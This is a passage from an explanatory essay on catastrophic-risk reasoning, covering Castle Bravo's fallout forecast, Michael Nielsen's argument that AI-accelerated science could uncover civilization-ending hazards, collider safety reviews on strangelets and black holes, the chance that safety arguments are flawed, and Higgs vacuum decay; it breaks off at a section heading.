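The forecasters could have done every sum correctly and still reached the wrong answer, because their model left out the main source of the fallout. A colleague who repeats a calculation will probably notice an arithmetic error, but won't notice that a process is missing if they use the same model.

Safety margins don't solve this problem either, because a margin can only enlarge a hazard that is already in the calculation. Bravo's forecasters, like Konopinski, Marvin and Teller in 1946, deliberately exaggerated the danger. They doubled the hours of fallout and widened the angle. But they had in effect set the dangerous fallout from the stratosphere at zero, so multiplying their estimate by any margin would still have left it out.

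Treating lithium-7 as inert would have been the same kind of error. It is a good example even if the reaction made little difference to this bomb, because nobody could have known the reaction was safe to ignore until they had measured it.

### Nielsen's argument about faster discovery

The physicist Michael Nielsen, known for his work on quantum computing, opens *Which Future?* with Castle Bravo. The essay, published in February 2026, is the text of a talk he gave at the Astera Institute, where he works. He repeats the lithium-7 explanation, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since the fallout is an equally good example of capable scientists missing a danger.

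Still, it is a reason to be cautious about such examples. A month after publishing the talk, Nielsen had to correct another one, the claim that square windows caused the crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner. Stories in which a single overlooked fact causes a disaster are memorable, so people repeat them even when the real causes were more complicated or remain unknown.

Nielsen argues that nature contains undiscovered destructive possibilities, and that people find them as a by-product of learning how the world works. The inventors of asbestos products, leaded petrol and CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer) meant to do good. Deep knowledge can usually serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics, for instance, led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but it also helped make nuclear weapons possible.

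He then supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field, makes science ten or a hundred times faster. That would speed up the discovery of dangers too, but defences would not automatically keep up, because many of them require a whole society to act together, and institutions change slowly. His main example is fire, which costs almost nothing to start, though by 2014 Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials, building rules and alarms.

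His greatest fear is that AI will discover "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that are cheap and simple to make and could end humanity. He considers this "very likely", but admits that people's intuitions about it differ widely and that a few examples rarely change them.

In January 2026 Nielsen saw very early signs that AI was speeding up science. His best example was protein design, where AI models predict the shapes of proteins well enough to help researchers design new ones. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned from the genetic sequences of about 128,000 genomes, and other groups hope to design whole biological systems nearly from scratch. Engineering is speeding up too. His earlier essay *ASI existential risk* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, which produces chip layouts in hours instead of the weeks or months that engineers need, and which has helped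 design several generations of Google's chips.

### Why an obedient AI would still be dangerous

Most research on AI safety aims to make AI systems do what their users and developers want. Nielsen thinks this doesn't remove the main danger, which comes from what the world makes possible. He compares this research to trying to make matches that can't start a harmful fire. Societies became safer from fire mostly by changing the surroundings in which matches are used.

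He gives three reasons why well-behaved AI systems would not be enough. Somebody will build versions without the restrictions, because armies and many companies have reasons to want them. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but they warned that further training might undo this protection. Lastly, AI that reliably does what customers want sells better, so making it obedient also speeds up its development and the discoveries that follow.

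The first two reasons mainly concern people who want to cause harm or are willing to risk it, but accidents can happen without such people. If an obedient AI unknowingly designed something like ice-nine, it would still have done what its user asked, so making it more obedient would not help.

A more careful AI, one that checks its designs for side effects and reports its doubts, might catch some dangers that its users never thought to ask about. Nielsen counts avoiding undesirable side effects as part of making AI behave well, so his own definition includes some protection against accidents. His comparison with matches is therefore too pessimistic, since a match can't examine its surroundings before it lights. But even a careful AI can check only for effects it knows enough to predict.

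### How many such hazards are there?

Nielsen's argument is much more worrying if many catastrophic hazards are within reach than if almost none are. He accepts that the degree of danger is uncertain, and suggests asking how vulnerable the world is instead of whether it is vulnerable at all. But most of his historical examples, such as asbestos and CFCs, show that inventors often miss serious harm. They don't show that discoveries capable of destroying civilization are common, and he describes CFCs as serious but not civilization-threatening.

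A simple calculation shows how much depends on the unknown number. Suppose that each major discovery has the same small chance *p* of causing a civilization-wide disaster by accident. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* discoveries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 discoveries carry a total risk of about 1 per cent, and 100,000 carry about 9.5 per cent. An AI that made science ten times faster would therefore create roughly a century's risk in a decade, although the speed would make no difference if *p* were zero.

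We can't determine the value of *p* from past discoveries. If humanity has made 10,000 major discoveries without such a disaster, the usual statistical rule gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that limit, the next 10,000 discoveries would have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. The safe record is therefore compatible with both a negligible risk and an enormous one, even if AI's discoveries are no more dangerous than ours.

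The economist Robin Hanson responded sceptically to Bostrom's vulnerable world paper on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in 2018. He had yet to see data showing that technology was making it steadily easier for small groups to do great damage by means such as weapons, germs or computer hacking, though many people believed this. He also warned against basing policy on extreme and unlikely scenarios. Stronger global government, which Bostrom discusses as a remedy, might bring extreme dangers of its own, he argued, and it is very hard to weigh those dangers against the ones it is meant to prevent.

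Hanson's demand for data is a fair challenge to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable. It is a weaker challenge to the fear of an accidental discovery, which might come without warning from a gradual rise in smaller harms. His concern about remedies applies to both, and Nielsen partly shares it. Nielsen notes that surveillance has been important to safety in fields from aviation to nuclear power, but fears that it could lead to authoritarian rule and admits that nobody yet knows how to get the safety without that risk.

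### Would foresight and defence speed up too?

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that people will deal with new dangers as they arise, with AI's help. For example, governments agreed to phase out CFCs after scientists showed that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. For every case like asbestos, he writes, existing institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of other innovations. But he argues that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

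The speed of discovery relative to the speed of defense matters more than either speed alone. If serious hazards come to light at an average rate of *r* per year and each takes *T* years to defend against, then on average *r* × *T* of them will be undefended at any moment.

| | New hazards per year | Years to build a defence | Undefended hazards on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI speeds up science | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
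| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Discovery and defence both ten times faster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nielsen in effect expects the second row, and his critics expect something closer to the third. AI could plausibly shorten the technical part of *T*, such as designing a vaccine or finding a safer material. It would do less to shorten the time governments take to agree on a treaty or builders take to replace a dangerous material in millions of homes.

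A Type-0 vulnerability does its damage when someone discovers it, so a defence built afterwards is no use. Only foresight can help, and it has sometimes worked because somebody thought of the danger first. Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the air, and the question was answered before anyone had built one. More recently, many of the scientists who warned about mirror life gave up their own work towards it.

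Castle Bravo offers some support for the optimists. The July 1954 estimate for lithium-7 relied mostly on measurements that already existed. Bates and Chadwick add that physicists already knew enough about how excited lithium-7 nuclei decay to expect the reaction. Nobody had put the evidence together, and an AI that can read a whole scientific literature should be good at that. The fallout was harder to predict because the planners lacked good measurements from Mike. They learned quickly after Bravo, and by early May they were mapping the fallout from another test across the open ocean, using equipment and methods they had put together at short notice.

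But someone has to want to search for hazards. Nielsen points out that companies pay for safety when accidents immediately hurt their own customers and everyone can see who is to blame. Airlines, for example, have cut deaths per passenger about fiftyfold in 50 years. Companies have much less reason to look for harm that appears decades later or falls on strangers. If AI makes all research cheaper, more of the extra effort will probably go to commercial discovery than to finding hazards, unless governments or other funders pay for the search.

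### The delay between an idea and an accident

Most discoveries also can't hurt anyone until people have done slow physical work. A laboratory has to make a newly designed protein before it can have any effect. Most groups that know how a nuclear weapon works have not been able to build one, because the material is scarce and governments guard it. This delay gives people time to examine a new idea. It also makes AI's rapid progress in fields such as mathematics a poor guide to how quickly physical hazards will arrive.

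The delay protects less against some hazards than others. An organism that copies itself needs to escape only once, and a few grams of it might be enough. In the 2000s, researchers doing ordinary laboratory work, on a far smaller scale than a bomb programme, accidentally created a mousepox virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. AI may also shorten the delay by choosing better experiments and running automated laboratories.

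Time helps only if people use it to look for what their model leaves out. Sixteen months passed between the Mike and Bravo tests, and by Bravo the planners had known for more than seven months that debris might fall from the stratosphere.

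## The collider safety reports and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Particle physicists have had to argue more than once that an experiment would not destroy the Earth. Their accelerators smash atomic nuclei, or smaller particles, together at nearly the speed of light, which can create forms of matter that nobody has observed. People outside the field have reasonably asked how anyone can know that such matter is harmless.

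*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes an early scare at the Bevalac, an accelerator in Berkeley that fired nuclei at fixed targets. Two theorists had suggested that a strongly compressed nucleus might turn into a denser and more stable kind of matter. If that matter could absorb its surroundings, it might consume the planet in seconds. In January 1978, after about three years of experiments with light nuclei, a committee met for a day and a half and agreed that the Bevalac could not make such matter. One reason was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had struck the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it.

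According to the cosmic-ray argument, an experiment is safe if nature has often produced the same conditions without disaster. The argument suited the Bevalac well because the machine fired fast nuclei at stationary ones, which also happens when cosmic rays hit the Moon. It was less suited to the next generation of machines.

### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides two beams of gold nuclei head-on. In 1999, shortly before it started up, readers of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might create strangelets, the lumps of strange matter in Bostrom's scenario. He called a disaster "not plausible". Newspapers reported the story anyway,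 and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, found that a strangelet would be dangerous only if four conditions held: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to reach other matter, a collision can make such a lump, and the lump has a negative electric charge.

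The charge matters because ordinary nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, surround itself with electrons and sit in the wall of the machine like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract a nearby nucleus and absorb it. The strangelet would then be positive for a while, but it could capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. The larger it grew, the more electrons it could capture at once, so its growth would be exponential.

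Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described how the process would end. Once the strangelet reached about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would be too heavy for solid matter to hold up and would sink to the centre of the Earth. It might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the planet.

Jaffe and colleagues thought each of the four conditions unlikely. Strange quarks are heavier than the up and down quarks of ordinary matter, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, giving it a positive charge. Small lumps should be less stable than large ones, because a larger share of their matter is at the surface. Strangelets are also cold and dense, so they are unlikely to form in the extreme heat of the collisions.

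The reviewers also estimated how often a collision would produce a negatively charged strangelet about as heavy as 20 protons. Earlier experiments had shown that each extra proton or neutron makes a cluster about 50 times rarer, and the reviewers lowered the estimate further for each of the 22 strange quarks the strangelet would need. They arrived at one strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the estimated chance of making even one strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

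### Why slow products are more dangerous

That estimate depends on theory, and theorists cannot reliably calculate the properties of strange matter. Cosmic rays seemed to offer a check that needed little theory. The reviewers calculated that iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at the same energies as an earlier Brookhaven machine.

Dar and colleagues noticed that the Moon could have survived for billions of years even if RHIC were dangerous. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products of the collision keep moving forward at close to the speed of light. A strangelet would be about as fragile as a nucleus, so it would almost certainly break up against the next few nuclei in its path. In a collider, the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet could emerge nearly at rest and survive. RHIC would be the first machine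 able to make strangelets that slow.

They found a natural process that resembles a collider in the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Strangelets from these collisions would slow down in the thin gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and convert them. Each conversion would release at least as much energy as a supernova, the explosion of a dying star, and astronomers would see it.

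Let *p* be the chance that one collision of heavy nuclei makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that about 10¹⁶ suitable collisions have occurred in the gas that forms a star like the Sun, so the average star would contain 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets. A galaxy with 25 billion stars, about 10 billion years old, would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year to strangelets. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if a completely new type had added half as many again. The loss must therefore be below 0.0025 stars a year, so *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, so the chance of catastrophe in that time is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million.

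This closes the first loophole but leaves another. If strangelets lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, those made in space would decay harmlessly, while one made at RHIC would have time to start growing. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) added other loopholes, including that a strangelet might turn into something harmless when it absorbed hydrogen, nearly the only element it would meet in space, but keep growing when it absorbed the heavier nuclei found on Earth.

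Jaffe and colleagues accepted that no limit based purely on observation was completely satisfactory. They also used the Moon to calculate limits on the risk, assuming that a small share of strangelets would be produced moving slowly enough to survive there. These limits varied enormously depending on which types and energies of collision they counted as similar to RHIC's. The table shows each limit and the expected number of deaths if the true risk were exactly that high, in a world of 6 billion people.

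| Evidence | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon: heavy nuclei hitting iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: heavy nuclei hitting iron, RHIC's energy | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| Supernovae: rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
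| Supernovae: destruction over up to a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

### How small a risk is small enough?

The death figures in the table follow the method in Kent's 2003 paper on catastrophic risk. Dar and colleagues had called a 2 in 100 million chance of catastrophe "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied it by the world's population and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. People are generally averse to risk, so they should regard a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain deaths of the expected number.

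Multiplying a probability by the size of the loss is a standard step in risk analysis, but Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who had derived the bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population. A better reply is that 2 in 100 million is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the 120 deaths are the most that the supernova evidence allows if its assumptions hold, and the true figure could be zero. Kent says this himself, but he objects to treating the limit as reassuring on its own.

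The first version of the Brookhaven review was even more careless. Its less favourable limits on the risk, based on the Moon's survival, were about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the reviewers wrote that these still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested how they might have made this mistake. On their most cautious assumptions, if a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival therefore all but rules out a near-certain disaster, but it is almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

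The reviewers withdrew the reassuring phrases after Kent criticized them, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understands it, the US government had authorized RHIC based partly on the original version of their report. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

Kent proposed his own limit, based on the United Kingdom's nuclear waste rules. The country's radiation protection board required the yearly risk from rare natural events at a disposal site to stay below one in a million. Such an event would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone on Earth would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The supernova limit, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is two million times as high.

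Counting future generations would lower Kent's limit further. If 10 billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, and each lived 100 years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives. The limit would then fall to 10⁻²² a year.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, discussed a much looser standard, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answers that a factory could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. He is more sympathetic to the argument that his limit ignores the benefits of research, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. Such benefits could justify accepting a risk larger than 10⁻¹⁵, but would not make it negligible.

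### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The reviewers found black holes at RHIC much easier to rule out. Even under the most generous assumptions, gravity in its collisions would be too weak by a factor of about 10²² to form one. Jaffe and colleagues called strong quantum effects of gravity at any foreseeable accelerator "a pipe dream".

Within a couple of years, physicists were taking seriously the possibility that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could make microscopic black holes. Some theories propose extra dimensions of space, too small for anyone to have noticed. At distances smaller than these dimensions, gravity would be far stronger than usual, and the LHC might have enough energy to make black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the case for safety changed in response. In 1999 physicists argued that colliders could not make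 black holes, and in 2003 a CERN group argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. Nearly all physicists accept the prediction that black holes evaporate, by emitting what is called Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this in a real black hole.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano gave an argument designed to hold even if Hawking was wrong. It has several layers, and each matters only if the ones before it fail.

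They began with evaporation, which should destroy such a black hole in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. They pointed out that Hawking's original calculation is not the only reason to expect evaporation. In quantum mechanics, an object decays unless some conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles.

Even if black holes are stable, most would form from charged particles and start out charged. Cosmic rays would have made many of these too, and electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth or, for the heaviest, inside the Sun, yet the Earth and Sun have survived. The danger therefore comes only from stable black holes that lose their charge, because a neutral one made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay. Dar and colleagues had found the same loophole for strangelets. But black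 holes are expected to lose their charge through a quantum process closely related to evaporation, and it is hard to see how they could do so without also evaporating.

If that odd combination were possible, a trapped black hole would start out far smaller than a proton, so it would rarely touch anything. Giddings and Mangano calculated the fastest growth that basic physics allows. If gravity returns to its familiar strength at distances beyond about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do noticeable damage. If the extra dimensions reach further, growth could be much quicker, and in one case with two extra dimensions, the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years.

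For these faster cases they turned to white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, so it is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. This time they assumed the slowest possible growth and found that if gravity stayed unusually strong beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every case is covered either by slow growth in the Earth or by the survival of white dwarfs. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a further check.

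Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". An LHC safety group that included Mangano, Ellis and Giudice reached the same conclusion in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). The white dwarf calculation still relies on estimates of which cosmic rays reach these stars and how often. Giddings and Mangano chose pessimistic values, but a more powerful collider requires new calculations. Sokolov and Pshirkov redid the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

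### A formula for arguments that might be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked what a reader should believe after an expert report gives a very small probability of disaster. The report's figure is the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but the reader wants the probability of disaster whether or not the argument is sound.

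Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

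where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose that it puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again 1 in 1,000. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Making the report's own figure even smaller would hardly change the total.

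The extra uncertainty would probably raise a risk estimate of one in a billion, because that figure is so close to zero that almost any other value would be higher. If the estimate were moderate, the uncertainty could just as easily lower it.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers don't need retracting. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but probably not thousands of times fewer.

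The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Total, for a reported risk of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

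A flawed argument often has a true conclusion. The flaws critics found weakened the strangelet arguments but did not make a strangelet any more likely to exist. A reader who already thought the disaster incredible could use the last row and leave the official figure unchanged. Ord and colleagues reply that few people would claim to know the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, and that anyone who relies on a very small value should argue for it.

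The formula also creates a problem for Kent's limit. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk can be below 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below 10⁻¹². No single safety report could establish that, so people would have to be almost certain that the experiment was harmless before they read the report.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

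Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The underlying theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. If T, M and C mean that each of these is good enough, and if calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

For example, if an argument's theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, its model a 99 per cent chance and its calculations a 99.9 per cent chance, there is a 1.2 per cent chance that at least one of them is flawed.

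Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. Kent, one of the critics, corrected his own paper in 2015 because it had doubled one of the Brookhaven limits.

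Ord and colleagues cite the Castle Bravo test as an example of a failed model, relying on the usual story about lithium-7. The test's fallout forecast is a more reliable example, because the planners' model left out most of the debris that came down. Ord and colleagues also cite Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old as an example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated the age from the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside it. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

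Different kinds of error need different checks, so it helps to know which kind is most likely. Rechecking the arithmetic could not have caught what Bravo's forecasters left out, but a group that built its own model from scratch might have. A gap in the theory may stay hidden from everyone until new evidence appears, as it did for Kelvin.

Separate arguments for the same conclusion protect against all three, provided that they do not share a weakness. If three independent arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them failed would be 1 in a million. If they shared an assumption with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, that chance would be at least 1 in 1,000. Giddings and Mangano's first two layers overlap because evaporation and the loss of charge depend on similar quantum physics. The white dwarf argument relies mostly on ordinary gravity and astronomy, so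 it adds much more protection than another calculation of Hawking radiation would.

Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach, but thought the LHC safety report should not be the final word. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the report's argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. The physicists would answer that the rest of what people know about matter already provides such an argument.

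### Survivors always see a world that survived

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years gives a false sense of security about how rarely natural events destroy planets. If such events struck each planet once every 100 million years on average, a planet would have a chance of only about e⁻⁴⁵, or 3 in 10²⁰, of lasting as long as the Earth has. But anyone considering the risk would be on one of the surviving planets, and would look back on the same long, safe history as we do.

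This bias undermines only some versions of the cosmic-ray argument. The supernova limit on strangelets avoids it, because we could see a distant star explode and survive to record the event. The bias is worst for disasters that would leave no witnesses, such as vacuum decay, in which empty space would change to a lower-energy state.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for the bias by using the date when the Earth formed. If catastrophes had been frequent since the Big Bang, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before much had been destroyed. With one catastrophe every 100 million years on average, survivors would be about 22,000 times rarer for each billion years later that their planet formed. The Earth formed when the universe was about 9 billion years old, which would be extraordinarily late. From the estimated ages of planets, they concluded with 99.9 per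 cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years. Because accelerators make these collisions much less often than nature does, this led to a limit of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators, as Ord and colleagues report.

But the correction may itself be wrong. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that if catastrophes destroy existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first 4.5 billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's age would then be no evidence about the rate. The correction works only if the same catastrophes also prevent new planets from forming, as vacuum decay would by destroying the material that planets form from. It would not work for a process that converts planets one at a time.

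RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their paper. Ord and colleagues present the episode as a case in which experts found a serious gap in a safety argument and fixed it. If the objection is right, the fix covers only some of the disasters it was meant to cover, which would support Ord and colleagues' point about hidden flaws even better.

### Would this reasoning forbid dropping a pencil?

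Ord and colleagues explain why the possibility of a mistaken safety argument does not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But they point out that nobody knows of a plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two imaginary risks cancel out. The strangelet scenario is different because it has definite steps that begin only if the collider runs.

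The lack of any known steps to catastrophe is a good reason to think that dropping a pencil is safe. It is less helpful for a hazard that nobody has thought of, since such a hazard has no known steps either. The case for safety then has to rely more on experience. People have dropped pencils countless times, and cosmic rays have produced collisions at least roughly like those in a collider. An AGI has no such natural counterpart, so this kind of argument can't be made for its safety.

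Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and readers should take official figures at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would become (0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶), or about one in 10 million, which is a hundred times the reported figure.

### Why the physicists relied on theory

Jaffe and colleagues thought that theory alone ruled out a disaster at RHIC, because several well-supported arguments would all have to be wrong at once for one to happen. They never treated the evidence from the Moon and supernovae as central to their case. They also distrusted the search for worst cases, because anyone free to assume arbitrarily strange physics can get around any limit on the risk, and doing so does not make a disaster more likely.

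They also had a theoretical reason to think that RHIC was safer than older machines. Higher energies make collisions hotter and leave fewer protons and neutrons in the hottest region, so strangelets should become rarer. Searches at lower energies had already found none. Later measurements at RHIC agreed well with simple models of how hot matter produces particles, and Ellis and colleagues used this to argue that the LHC was very unlikely to make strangelets either. This evidence is more useful than the fact that RHIC did not destroy the Earth, since people would still have been alive to see measurements that disagreed with the models.

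The safety reports were probably right about the physics. Even Kent accepts that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct, and none of the critics gave a positive reason to expect a dangerous strangelet or black hole. But the strength of that case depends on expert judgement, and the experts had an interest in the answer. Richard Posner, an American judge whose book on catastrophic risks Kapusta discusses, complained that the Brookhaven reviewers had strong motives to see the experiments go ahead. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, John Ellis, who worked on the LHC review, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and called them a "foregone conclusion".

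The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero suggested a remedy in 2000. One team would assess the danger as objectively as it could, and another would genuinely try to prove the experiment dangerous. Kent took on the second role without being asked, and his criticism led the Brookhaven reviewers to withdraw their "comfortable margin of error".

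## Whether advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is a change of empty space to a lower-energy state. It would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, whereas strangelets and black holes would at worst consume the Earth. Vacuum decay has a definite mechanism, and the measured masses of two particles suggest that our vacuum may be able to decay. But the ways of starting it that physicists have examined require machines far beyond anything people can build. Some also require such precise preparation that they look even less likely to happen by accident than on purpose.

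### A valley that may not be the lowest

Even empty space contains fields, and physicists call the state in which all of them are at their resting values a "vacuum". Most fields rest at zero, but the Higgs field, which gives electrons, quarks and some other particles their mass, rests at a higher value.

The energy of a piece of empty space depends on the value of the Higgs field. On a graph of that energy, our universe sits at the bottom of a valley. The vacuum is stable if there is no deeper valley. If there is a deeper one beyond a ridge, the vacuum is only metastable, which means it survives small disturbances but a large enough one could carry it over the ridge.

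Far from our valley, the curve is close to

*V* = *λh*⁴/4

where *V* is the energy density, *h* is the strength of the field and *λ* measures how strongly the field acts on itself. The value of *λ* changes slowly as *h* increases. While *λ* is positive, a stronger field costs more energy. If *λ* turns negative, the curve plunges. The mass of the Higgs boson, the field's particle, fixes *λ* at the energies that physicists can test, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, pulls it down at higher ones.

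Physicists give both masses and field strengths in GeV (billions of electronvolts), and a proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) puts the ridge at a field strength of about 10¹⁰ GeV, though the uncertainty is large.

### How a bubble would grow

The decay would begin in one tiny region, which would become a bubble of the new vacuum. The inside of the bubble has less energy than the space around it, but its wall costs energy. If the wall costs *σ* per unit of area and the inside saves *ε* per unit of volume, a bubble of radius *r* has the energy

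*E* = 4π*r*²*σ* − (4/3)π*r*³*ε*

The energy needed to form the wall dominates in a small bubble, so the bubble shrinks and disappears. The total energy peaks at *r* = 2*σ*/*ε*. Beyond that radius the bubble releases energy by growing, so it expands. By the time it reaches twice that radius, it has released the peak energy plus four times that amount. The formula assumes a thin wall, and a bubble in the Higgs field would have a thick one, but its growth would still depend on the balance between the energy needed for the wall and the energy released inside.

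A bubble larger than this critical radius would keep growing, because every part of space would supply it with the same energy. Only the expansion of the universe would limit the damage, by carrying distant galaxies away too fast for the bubble to catch them. Inside the bubble, fundamental particles would become so heavy that gravity would overwhelm the other forces and atoms would collapse, according to Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024).

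A bubble could also appear without any trigger, by quantum tunnelling through the ridge. The same article gives the expected wait as about 10⁷⁹⁰ years for a cube of space more than three billion light years across, while the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old.

### Why the mass of the top quark matters

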